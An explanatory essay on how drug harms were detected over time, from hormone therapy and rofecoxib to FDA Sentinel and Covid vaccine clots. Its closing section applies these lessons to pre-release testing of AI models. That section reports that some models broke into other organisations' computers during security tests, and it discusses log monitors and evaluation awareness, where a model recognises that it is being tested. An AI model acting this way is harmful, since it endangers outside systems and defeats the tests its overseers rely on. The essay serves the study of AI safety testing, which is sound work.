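Randomised trials did not show that hormone therapy protected women against heart disease. In a 1998 trial of 2,763 women who already had heart disease, there were 172 heart attacks and heart disease deaths in the hormone group and 176 in the placebo group. The Women's Health Initiative tested oestrogen combined with a progestin, a synthetic form of progesterone, in 16,608 mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79. Its organisers stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because breast cancer was more common in the hormone group and the overall harms outweighed the benefits.

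| Cases per 10,000 women per year | Hormones | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **Heart attacks and heart disease deaths** | 37 | 30 |
| **Strokes** | 29 | 21 |
| **Blood clots in the lung** | 16 | 8 |
| **Invasive breast cancer** | 38 | 30 |
| **Bowel cancer** | 10 | 16 |
| **Hip fractures** | 10 | 15 |

Heart disease was 29 per cent more common with the hormones, rather than 44 per cent less common. A parallel trial in women who had had their wombs removed, reported in 2004, found that oestrogen alone did not protect the heart either.

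Researchers at first blamed confounding. Women who took hormones tended to be richer, thinner and better educated, and they saw doctors more often. Patients who take a pill faithfully for years also tend to do better, even when the pill is a placebo, as the clofibrate trial had shown. Statisticians can adjust for income or weight if someone has measured them, but nobody had a good measure of how carefully a woman looked after her health.

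Another explanation is that the cohort studies began following hormone users too late. The trial found that the extra heart disease was concentrated in the first year of treatment. A cohort study that compares current users with non-users mostly counts women who have already taken hormones for years, and misses many of those who fell ill soon after starting. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it were a trial, following women from the time they began treatment, and most of the apparent protection disappeared. Heart disease was 42 per cent more common among new users in the first two years and 4 per cent less common over the whole period, though both figures were compatible with no effect.

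The nurses were also younger when they started hormones, mostly around menopause, whereas the women in the trial were 63 on average. When the Women's Health Initiative researchers pooled their two trials in 2007, heart disease was 24 per cent less common with hormones among women within ten years of menopause and 28 per cent more common among those at least 20 years past it. The figure for the younger women could easily be chance, but the trend with years since menopause was less likely to be. In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove heart disease from the boxed warnings on these products, partly because of the evidence on younger women.

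The cohort studies had already correctly linked hormones to more breast cancer and blood clots, and to fewer hip fractures. They were wrong about heart disease, the outcome that depends most on how people live. Doctors who relied on these studies prescribed hormones to healthy women to prevent heart disease, but the hormones did not prevent it.

### Rofecoxib

With the arthritis drug rofecoxib, by contrast, the warning came from a randomised trial, and researchers needed other evidence to interpret it. The trial, published in 2000, compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The full count was 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and four on naproxen. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, whereas aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevents about a quarter to a third.

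David Graham of the FDA and colleagues looked for an answer with a case-control study inside a cohort, using the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan. They identified 1.4 million people who had taken rofecoxib or a similar painkiller, found 8,143 who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease, and compared each with about four others of the same age and sex. To reduce confounding, they compared rofecoxib mainly with celecoxib, a rival drug that doctors gave to similar patients. The odds ratio was 1.47 at standard doses of rofecoxib and 3.58 at higher ones. Naproxen did not appear to protect the heart.

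Graham presented these results in August 2004. The following month the manufacturer, Merck, stopped a placebo-controlled trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Of 1,287 patients on the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck took the drug off the market on 30 September.

The health plan records and the placebo trial gave consistent results. The records helped show how risk varied with dose, which the trial had too few cases to show well, and the trial made it less likely that the records' odds ratio of 1.47 was due to confounding. But nobody had been routinely searching such records for unexpected harms, and in 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a system to do it.

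### Sentinel

The FDA responded with the Sentinel System, which reached full scale in 2016. It covered at least 100 million people by then, according to the FDA. Insurers and health plans keep their own patient records but convert them into a common format. When the FDA has a question, a central team sends each of them the same program, and they send back only totals. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) counts 128.7 million people whose data were still accumulating in April 2024.

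Sentinel can measure very rare harms if they appear quickly. Its pilot project studied a rotavirus vaccine because an earlier one had caused intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. A trial of the newer vaccine in about 70,000 infants had found no increased risk. In 2014, the pilot estimated from records of nearly 1.3 million doses that the vaccine caused about 1.5 extra cases for every 100,000 infants who received a first dose.

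Sentinel analyses can also weaken a suspicion. A registry of pregnancies had suggested that modafinil and armodafinil, drugs that keep people awake, caused heart defects in babies, but the registry was small and its comparison was open to confounding. Two Sentinel analyses found no such link. Sentinel has also contributed to a warning. After a published report described dangerously low blood sugar in a baby taking a beta-blocker, Sentinel measured how often this happened in children, and the FDA used the result, with other evidence, to add a warning to the whole class.

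Since 2022 the FDA has used Sentinel to search for harms that nobody has yet suspected, by scanning thousands of diagnoses for any that are unusually common after people take a drug. So far the scans have mostly found reactions already known from trials. Two scans produced alerts that the FDA looked into further and then closed without a full evaluation. The drugs may be safe, but the first scans left out cancer and pregnancy, where delayed harms are most likely.

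How Sentinel will be run in the future is unsettled. In March 2026 the FDA gave Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, which runs the system, a temporary contract worth up to $31.7 million that could last until September 2027, according to HigherGov (2026). The FDA's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026) describes a planned replacement, in which one contractor would buy access to health data and deliver it to a platform the government owns.

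The FDA's present system, Sentinel, cannot study most of the safety concerns that the agency brings to it. Its core database was inadequate for 197 of 330 concerns (60 per cent) between 2016 and 2021, according to a Sentinel System presentation (2024), often because the insurance records lacked clinical details such as laboratory results. The Sentinel Operations Center's figures for 2022 to 2024, which leave out most pregnancy questions, list only three concerns with too few patients and 25 for which the records did not follow patients for long enough. Most of those 25 involved cancer.

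Americans often change insurers, so a patient's record may end years before a tumour appears. Sentinel has linked 11.8 million births to the mothers' records, and such data could connect a drug taken in pregnancy with an illness in the child. But its records begin in 2000, so the oldest of those children are now in their mid-twenties. To find a delayed harm like that of DES, Sentinel would need to have tracked them since birth.

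## How long reliable detection took, and why

The time between a drug's first wide use and action against it has ranged from about six weeks to as much as three decades. The table gives the dates for five of the best-known cases.

| Drug and harm | Wide use began | First published suspicion | Accepted proof | Drug restricted or withdrawn | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elixir Sulfanilamide:** kidney failure | September 1937 | October 1937 | October 1937 | October 1937 | About six weeks |
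| **Thalidomide:** malformations | 1957 | November 1961 | 1962 | November 1961 | About four years |
| **Diethylstilbestrol (DES):** cancer in daughters | 1940s | April 1971 | 1971 | November 1971 | Up to three decades |
| **Practolol:** eye, skin and bowel damage | 1970 | 1973 | 1975 | December 1975 | About five years |
| **Rofecoxib:** heart attacks | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 | September 2004 | About five years |

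With DES, nearly all the delay came before anyone suspected the drug, and the FDA issued its warning seven months after the first paper. With rofecoxib, researchers reported the excess heart attacks in print about 18 months after launch, but the drug stayed on sale for almost four more years. Thalidomide left the German market before most experts accepted the proof.

Older drugs could go unquestioned for much longer. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. According to Fornasier and colleagues, a doctor named Douthwaite suggested in 1938 that it caused bleeding in the gut, and proof that it damaged the gut came only in 1955.

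### When each method came into use

| Method | First use | Legal requirement | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Animal toxicity tests** | By the 1920s | 1938 in the US, as evidence of safety; 1963, before human trials | 1940s, with tests for cancer and birth defects from the 1960s |
| **Doctors' reports of suspected harm** | By 1893, for deaths under anaesthesia | 1963, for American companies | 1964 in Britain, 1968 internationally |
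| **Case-control studies** | 1926 for a disease, 1961 for a drug | None in general, but since 2007 the FDA can order studies after sale | 1970s |
| **Randomised trials** | 1947 | 1962 in the US, with detailed rules in 1970 | 1970s |
| **Linked patient records** | 1970s | 2007, when Congress ordered a national system | 1980s for researchers, 2016 for the FDA |
| **Statistical screening of reports** | 1998, in its modern form | 2012 in the European Union | Around 2000 |

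Reporting of suspected harms has the longest history. In 1848 Hannah Greener, a girl in the north of England, died after doctors gave her chloroform for the removal of an infected toenail. More deaths followed, and *The Lancet* set up a commission that asked doctors in Britain and its colonies to report deaths under anaesthesia. It published the results in 1893, 71 years before Britain had a permanent reporting scheme for all medicines.

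Sometimes the law came before the science. The 1938 Act required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" when few such methods existed. Junod writes that disasters increased the FDA's legal powers, but that the science of testing "did not accelerate in tandem".

### Studies of delay across many drugs

To measure how long detection usually takes, which famous disasters can't show, most studies start with every new drug that the FDA approved in some period and record when the agency acted on a new danger. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) searched 26 annual volumes of a standard book of drug labels for new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) and *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach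 and colleagues, 2026) also counted the FDA's public safety announcements. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) added ordinary label warnings, for cancer drugs that the FDA had given early approval based on surrogate endpoints.

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, started with drugs that had been withdrawn in at least one country and searched back for the first report of the harm that led to each withdrawal.

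| Study | Drugs | Share with a new danger | Time on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasser and colleagues** | 548 approved 1975–1999 | 20% over 25 years (estimate) | Half of all changes came within 7 years |
| **Onakpoya and colleagues** | 462 withdrawn, nearly all 1953–2013 | All, by design | Median of 8 years to the first report and 18 to the first withdrawal |
| **Downing and colleagues** | 222 approved 2001–2010 | 31% within 10 years | Median of 4.2 years to the first action |
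| **Doernberg and colleagues** | 560 approved 2001–2019 | 23% in a median of 12 years | See below |
| **Mooghali and colleagues** | 52 cancer drugs approved 2011–2020 | 69% by April 2025 | Median of 2.2 years to the first action |

The shares differ so much partly because the studies counted different things. Most of the actions on cancer drugs were ordinary warnings, and only 6 of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning. Withdrawals are much rarer than warnings. Lasser and colleagues estimated that a drug had a 4 per cent chance of being withdrawn over 25 years, and *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 of the 528 drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009, also 4 per cent, had left the market.

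The length of follow-up matters too. Only 56 of Lasser's 548 drugs (10 per cent) had received a new boxed warning or been withdrawn by 2000, but many had been on sale for just a few years. To allow for this, the researchers estimated the risk for each year on sale from the drugs that had been sold for that long, then combined these risks to get 20 per cent over 25 years. The FDA said the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002). Yet when Lasser's group extended the study to 748 drugs approved up to 2009, it found even longer delays. Half of the boxed warnings came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, The Hospitalist reported.

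Short follow-up can also create a false impression of progress. For drugs launched after 1960, Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of four years to the first report and ten to the first withdrawal, about half the figures for all 462 drugs. They credit better monitoring, which is probably part of the reason. But their list ends in 2013, so it could include a drug launched in 2005 only if it was withdrawn within eight years, while it could include one launched in 1955 even if withdrawal took almost 60 years.

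The same bias should have made the interval between the first report and the first withdrawal look shorter over time. But for drugs launched after 1960, that interval had a median of three years and did not consistently shrink. Drugs whose harms doctors reported early did not leave the market any sooner after the report.

Even deaths did not always lead to quick action. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined drugs withdrawn because of deaths. Of 81 launched after 1950, 31 left the market in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 38 took more than two years. The researchers found no improvement over 60 years.

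Doernberg and colleagues tested whether the 2007 law that gave the FDA new powers over drugs already on sale made a difference. They found no clear change in the time to the first safety action. But among drugs that had an action within five years of approval, the median time fell from 3.1 years before the law took effect to 1.8 years afterwards. This comparison leaves out every harm found later, so it is weak evidence that detection became faster overall.

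### What counts as reliable

The next table measures time from 1938, when American law first required evidence that drugs were safe.

| Meaning of "reliable detection" | When it became possible | Years after 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors can report a striking, early harm to a central office | 1964 to 1968 | 26 to 30 |
| Researchers can test a suspicion about a delayed harm | 1971 to 1979 | 33 to 41 |
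| A regulator can use routine records to measure a harm across a large population | About 2016 | 78 |
| Regulators can find an unsuspected harm that takes decades to appear | Not yet | – |

These dates show when the tools became available, but regulators did not always use them well. Britain had run its Yellow Card scheme for a decade before it recognised the damage from practolol.

A stricter test is whether regulators discover most serious harms within, say, five years of a drug's launch. They seem to have nearly met it if judged by Downing's median of 4.2 years, but not if judged by the 12 years for boxed warnings. The 12-year figure is the better guide to serious harms because Downing's covers only the first action on each drug, includes milder announcements and comes from a shorter follow-up.

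*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* points out that withdrawals are rare and depend on more than a drug's safety. This makes them an imperfect measure, even though they are easy to count. Norway and Sweden, for example, withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, 22 years after the first recorded death. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it on sale throughout.

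By a reasonable estimate, it took about four decades to learn to reliably detect rare and delayed harms that somebody already suspects. Regulators still cannot reliably find delayed harms that nobody suspects.

### Why it took so long

Latency set a minimum detection time that no effort could shorten. The DES daughters who developed cancer were 19 on average, so most of the delay in detection was the time it took them to grow up. For thalidomide, the minimum was about eight months of the four years that detection took. Some harms also take longer to notice. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that the first report of harm from a slimming drug took a median of 5.5 years for heart damage and 15 years for drug abuse.

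Waiting for methods to be invented explains less of the delay than one might expect. Janet Lane-Claypon, a British doctor, published a case-control study of breast cancer in 1926, and in 1950 other researchers used the method to link smoking with lung cancer. Weicker's comparison of 140 mothers needed nothing more advanced. Randomised trials were an exception, because before 1947 doctors had no established way to keep their own choices from biasing a comparison.

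Doctors and governments were slow to adopt methods that already existed. In 1753, Lind published evidence that citrus fruit cures scurvy, but the British Navy did not supply the fruit to its ships until 1795. Junod explains that American courts still tended to treat experiments on patients as malpractice in the early 1930s. In 1935, a Michigan court accepted that medicine needed some experiments, provided that the patient consented and the doctor did not stray too far from normal practice. Shortly before the Second World War, FDA scientists published advice on designing trials, but included a note that it was "an objective, a pattern, and not a regulation".

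Data and computing mattered most for harms that resemble common illnesses. In the 1960s nobody could look up everyone who had taken a drug and see what happened to them, but by the 1990s researchers could do so for at least some populations. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* tested a method that compares how often the same patient falls ill on and off a drug. In British general practice records from 1997 and 1998, the method produced 14 signals of possible harm, five of which were not on the drugs' labels at the time. But it missed the link between the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and inflamed tendons, which was already on the label.

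Even when patient records exist, they may not be analysed quickly. Graham's study of rofecoxib used records that ended in December 2001, but he did not present the results until August 2004. Sentinel reached full scale nine years after Congress ordered it.

The last cause is resistance by companies, doctors and regulators. Grünenthal disputed the nerve damage from thalidomide for two years while the drug was also harming embryos. Doctors kept prescribing DES after the 1953 trial found no benefit. In February 2001 the FDA's advisers discussed the heart attacks linked to rofecoxib, but the agency and Merck did not agree on a new label until April 2002.

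Some delays of this kind involved no scientific question. Lasser and colleagues found that timolol received a boxed warning about stopping treatment suddenly in 1983, while two similar beta-blockers received the same warning later, metoprolol in 1985 and atenolol in 1987. They also give examples of drugs whose dangers had appeared before approval. One was alosetron, a bowel drug that left the market in November 2000, nine months after approval, because it damaged the colon. Researchers had already reported that damage in its trials.

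Resistance was not the only reason for the interval between a first report and a withdrawal. Many early suspicions prove wrong, and a regulator that acted on every one would remove useful drugs. But the 2007 law gave the FDA deadlines for negotiating label changes and let it impose them if a company would not agree. Doernberg and colleagues told AJMC, in *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, that these changes could explain some of the earlier actions.

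More effort could have shortened some of these delays by years. A register of birth defects, with someone assigned to ask mothers about drugs, might have exposed the harm from thalidomide in 1959 or 1960. A trial designed in 2000 to measure heart attacks, or a prompt search of health plan records, might have settled by 2002 whether rofecoxib caused them. More effort would have saved less time with practolol, because the bowel damage took an average of almost four years to appear. It could hardly have revealed the DES cancers much sooner, but doctors could have spared most of the daughters if they had stopped prescribing the drug when it failed its trial in 1953.

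Requiring companies to look for harm also seems to help detect it. Among the cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues studied, 12 of the 13 whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for those analyses because it was already worried about the drugs, so the requirement may not account for the whole difference.

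### The vaccine clots of 2021

In 2021, regulators detected a very rare harm within weeks. Two Covid vaccines, from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, used a modified adenovirus, a type of common cold virus, to carry a gene into cells. In a few people, the vaccines caused blood clots, often in the veins of the brain, and a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. CIDRAP's *Researchers pinpoint cause of rare but life-threatening blood clots* (2026) puts the risk at about 1 in 200,000. By the rule of three, researchers would have needed a trial with about 600,000 vaccinated people to be fairly sure of seeing at least one case.

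Britain began using the AstraZeneca vaccine on 4 January 2021. According to *Association of COVID-19 vaccines ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2*, several groups of doctors reported the syndrome in late February. Austria suspended one batch on 7 March, and on 7 April British regulators announced "a possible link", as *Association of cerebral venous thrombosis with recent COVID-19 vaccination* records. The announcement came three months after first use and about six weeks after the first reports.

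Doctors noticed the blood clots linked to the AstraZeneca vaccine because they were in unusual places and the patients had too few platelets. A count of all clots would not have revealed the danger, because clots are common. By 10 March European regulators knew of 30 people with clots among more than 5 million who had received the vaccine, according to *Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID‐19 vaccination*, and they saw no overall excess. By 22 March the European database held 86 reports of clots in the veins of the brain or abdomen, 18 of them fatal, from places where about 25 million people had received the vaccine, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine*.

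The FDA authorised the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 27 February 2021. About six weeks later, on 13 April, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause after six reports of brain clots with low platelets. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by then, according to *A Review on Current COVID-19 Vaccines*. The FDA had also learned of the elixir of 1937 about six weeks after it went on sale, but the elixir killed many of its users, whereas the vaccine had produced about one known case per million doses.

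*Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) describes how the reporting system worked. The system had received 13,725 reports on this vaccine by 21 April, and 97 per cent of them were about non-serious events. Staff sought medical records for every report of a serious event. The emergency authorisation required health workers to report serious events, which they do not have to do for ordinary drugs.

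Conditions were unusually favourable in other ways. Millions of people received the vaccine within weeks, the illness was distinctive, and the alarm had already been raised in Europe. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that symptoms began a median of eight days after vaccination. The vaccine's main trial had included one case, in a man under 50, but that had not been enough to stop the vaccine's authorisation.

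Even this quick response came too late to prevent most of the injuries. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) counts 54 American cases among people vaccinated by the end of August, 39 of them vaccinated before the pause. Regulators knew of only six when they acted. Some of the other 33 people had probably not fallen ill yet, and doctors had not recognised or reported the rest. The later count implies nearly six cases per million doses given before the pause, more than six times the rate that the first six reports suggested.

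Regulators acted before the clots were fully explained. By April 2021 researchers had found that patients had antibodies against a blood protein called platelet factor 4. Researchers did not identify the exact molecular trigger until 2026, according to Flinders University's *Scientific sleuthing solves vaccine side-effect* (2026).

### The RECOVERY trial

The British RECOVERY trial showed how quickly researchers can now measure a treatment's effect on a common, early outcome. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020 and randomly assigned people in hospital with Covid to one of several existing drugs or to usual care alone. Doctors filled in short forms, and the organisers used National Health Service records to help identify who had died within 28 days.

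On 5 June the organisers announced that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors in many countries were giving to Covid patients, did not help. In the published results, 27 per cent of the 1,561 patients on the drug died, compared with 25 per cent of the 3,155 on usual care. Chance could explain the difference, so the trial did not prove the drug harmful, but it ruled out a large benefit. On 16 June the organisers announced that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives. Among patients on ventilators, 29 per cent of those who received it died, compared with 41 per cent of those who did not.

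Both answers came within three months of the first enrolment. In the 1980s, a trial of heart rhythm drugs took almost two years to show that encainide and flecainide were killing patients. RECOVERY was faster because thousands of patients joined within weeks and about a quarter of its patients died within a month. The same design cannot detect rare or delayed harms as quickly. If none of 1,561 patients has a particular reaction in 28 days, the reaction could still affect 1 patient in 520 during that time, and any number of patients later.

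### The argument that caution costs lives

Restricting a useful medicine can also harm people. MacNeil and colleagues estimated that resuming the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for all American adults would lead to 26 cases of the clotting syndrome over six months and prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from Covid. Use resumed after a ten-day pause, with a warning. Meanwhile, the share of people willing to take that vaccine had fallen from 49 to 19 per cent.

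Economists and doctors made a broader version of this argument after 1962. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the new drugs introduced in the United States and Britain in the decade after the amendments. The drugs generally reached Britain earlier, and several times as many were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. This gap became known as the "drug lag".

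In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to calculate the cost of the 1962 amendments to US drug law. He used sales figures from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without them, and attributed nearly all of the shortfall to the law. He then checked whether doctors and patients lost interest in new drugs as they gained experience with them, which would suggest that the drugs had disappointed. He found little sign that the law had kept bad drugs off the market, and concluded that it cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their prescriptions.

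Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the number of new drugs per unit of research spending had dropped about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, and about threefold in Britain. If so, regulation probably caused only part of the American decline. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a major advance.

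A more serious weakness of Peltzman's way of judging quality is that it assumes doctors learn from experience which drugs are bad. They could not do this with encainide and flecainide, which killed patients while appearing to work. Sales figures can show that a sleeping pill doesn't work, but they are little help in detecting a harm that doctors mistake for the patient's disease.

Practolol, which never went on general sale in the United States, shows the case for and against waiting to approve new drugs. American patients avoided the blindness and bowel damage that it caused in Britain. But a trial published in 1975 suggested that it also reduced deaths after some heart attacks, and American doctors had few other beta-blockers to offer. Countries that wait can also learn from harm to patients elsewhere, as the United States did with thalidomide, but only if another country uses the drug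 first.

How much waiting harms patients depends largely on what else they can take. Lasser and colleagues proposed a higher standard for new drugs when safe and effective ones already exist, or when the condition is not serious. That standard would have kept thalidomide off the market as a sleeping pill without delaying streptomycin for tuberculosis.

### User fees

In 1992 Congress tried to reduce the drug lag by letting the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers and agreed to meet deadlines. Typical approval times fell from about two years to about one by the end of the decade, and new drugs increasingly reached American patients first.

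Boxed warnings and market withdrawals became somewhat more common after the law. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), the extended study by Lasser's group, compared drugs approved before and after it. Over up to 16 years, 21.2 of every 100 older drugs and 26.7 of every 100 newer ones received a boxed warning or left the market. The researchers could not establish that faster review was the cause. The FDA may also have become more willing to issue warnings, which would produce the same pattern even if the drugs were equally safe.

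Downing's results suggest that deadlines may matter more for drug safety than the speed of review. Drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety events as other drugs, but drugs that it reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many as those with longer reviews. Reviewers may finish quickly when the evidence is clear, and approve doubtful drugs when time is running out.

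Rofecoxib supports the case for slower reviews. The FDA approved it in May 1999, six months after Merck applied. The trial that revealed the drug's heart attack risk began in January 1999 and ended in 2000. If the review had taken two years, as was common before 1992, the FDA would probably have seen the results before deciding.

Faster approval also makes it more important to monitor drugs after they go on sale, because more people take a drug before its harms are known. Yet Congress did not allow the FDA to spend the fees on this monitoring for the first ten years of the programme.

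## Testing AI systems for hidden misbehaviour before release

Like drug companies, AI developers test a new system before they release it, but they have several advantages that drug testers have never had. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, is essentially a very large file of numbers. Its developer can copy the file and run the copies millions of times, or return one to an earlier point in a task, change a single fact and run it again. Researchers can also measure activity inside the model and read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act.

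It is also easier to establish cause than in a drug trial. If a model uploads malicious code during a test, researchers can see in the log that the model did it, so they don't need a comparison group. But they have to find that log among many others. Developers use other models to search the logs, and the false alarms these produce act much like the background rate of an illness in a drug study. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 run in 100,000, and the model checking the logs wrongly flags 1 run in 1,000. Among 100,000 runs, there will be about 100 false alarms and one real failure.

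Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a search of this kind in 2026 after learning that some of its models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. It scanned about 481 million records of tests and training runs, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out. The search found only the four incidents the company already knew about. An earlier, narrower search had found three.

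### What a clean test rules out

If a model completes 100,000 independent test runs without a failure, its highest plausible failure rate is 3 in 100,000 by the rule of three. Few medicines are tested on that many people; the median for new European drugs is about 1,800. But people use AI systems far more often than they start a new medicine. At ten million uses a day, a rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean 300 failures daily.

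| Independent runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at ten million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 a day |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 a day |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 a day |
| 11 billion | 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 a year |

A developer may be able to do 30 million runs if each is one short answer, but not if each is a long task. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. At that length, 100,000 runs would take 1 million to 3.4 million hours of the model's working time.

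Long tasks also raise the problem of latency again, because running ten copies for one hour each does not show what one copy does in its tenth hour. Anthropic reviewed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that long tasks were hard to test in so short a time, and that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use.

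### Why 100,000 runs may count as 1,000

The rule of three holds only for independent runs. Test runs are often not independent, because researchers reuse the same prompts (the questions or instructions they give the model).

Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 always makes a model misbehave and the others never do. If researchers try 100,000 different prompts, they will include about ten bad ones and almost certainly see a failure. If they instead try 1,000 prompts a hundred times each, they still have 100,000 runs, but they have a 90 per cent chance of including no bad prompts. The rule of three should then use the 1,000 prompts rather than the 100,000 runs, which raises the upper limit at ten million uses a day from 300 failures a day to 30,000.

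Real prompts seldom divide so neatly, but misbehaviour does cluster. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that the risk often lies in the few prompts most likely to produce the behaviour. Anthropic's four incidents also clustered. They involved seven runs, all in tests built by the same outside partner. In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was attempting the same exercise and attacked the same target.

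Copies of a model are also more alike than patients are. A drug reaction may affect one patient in 10,000 because that person has an unusual immune system or takes a second medicine. A prompt that triggers misbehaviour in one copy of a model will probably do so in the others, and a user who discovers it can post it online. The failure rate could then rise quickly even though the model had not changed.

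The choice of test tasks matters as much as their number. Good behaviour on 100,000 coding tasks is weak evidence of how a model will treat a lonely teenager who talks to it every night for a year. Regulators approve a drug for particular diseases at particular doses, so a trial can study the intended use. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that developers often design AI systems to be open-ended, which makes it hard to define what a test should measure. They add that by December 2023 fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations took account of how people and AI systems interact.

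### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if a failure's probability is far below 1 in *n*, then *n* ordinary samples will nearly always contain no failures, whether the true probability is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 100 billion billion. They studied a very simple case, the probability that a model's next token (a word or part of a word) is a particular one.

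Jones and colleagues extended forecasting to harmful answers. They do not just record whether a prompt produced a bad answer. They estimate the chance that it would, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. Then they examine how the worst prompt's chance grows as the number of prompts increases. They found that each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the logarithm of that chance by about the same factor, so they can fit a line to the ten worst prompts and extend it. In this invented example the factor is two-thirds:

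| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt produces a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000, or 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460, or 10⁻²·⁷ |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60, or 10⁻¹·⁸ |

Testing one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no failures. According to the forecast, a larger set of users will include someone whose prompt makes the model fail fairly often.

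The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That margin is wide, like the difference between a drug reaction in 1 user in 1,000 and one in 1 user in 10,000, but an ordinary test would have given no figure. Each forecast rests on only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can distort it. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did.

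A second approach is to make the failure more common and then correct for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how researchers altered a model's internal activity to create an "unsafe version" that gives harmful answers more readily. Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model. Each one then counts as a thousandth of a failure:

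50 × (1/1,000) ÷ 500 = 1 in 10,000

The researchers could estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples. By the rule of three, they would have needed about 30,000 ordinary samples to be fairly sure of seeing at least one failure.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approach the rare failure in steps. Their method works on models that outsiders can reach only by sending prompts. They measured how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. In a simplified version, researchers send 100 prompts and keep the ten that produce the longest answers. They generate 100 variations that do at least as badly as those ten, keep the worst ten again, and repeat. If 20 of the fourth set of 100 reach the length that counts as a failure, the estimated probability is:

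0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 answers for some estimates. But the method depends on the failure being a matter of degree, as the length of an answer is. It would be much harder to use for a model that either sabotages a program or leaves it alone, because no prompt would produce a partial failure. The estimates also varied a lot depending on how the researchers generated prompts, and the researchers warn against treating the estimates as failure rates in actual use.

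All of these methods require researchers to define the failure beforehand. They can show how rare a suspected harm is, but they offer little help with a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Blinding the model

The biggest difference between testing a drug and testing an AI model is that the model may recognise that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and researchers have begun to measure it. In drug trials, researchers have to blind only the patients and doctors, because the drug cannot detect that it is in a trial.

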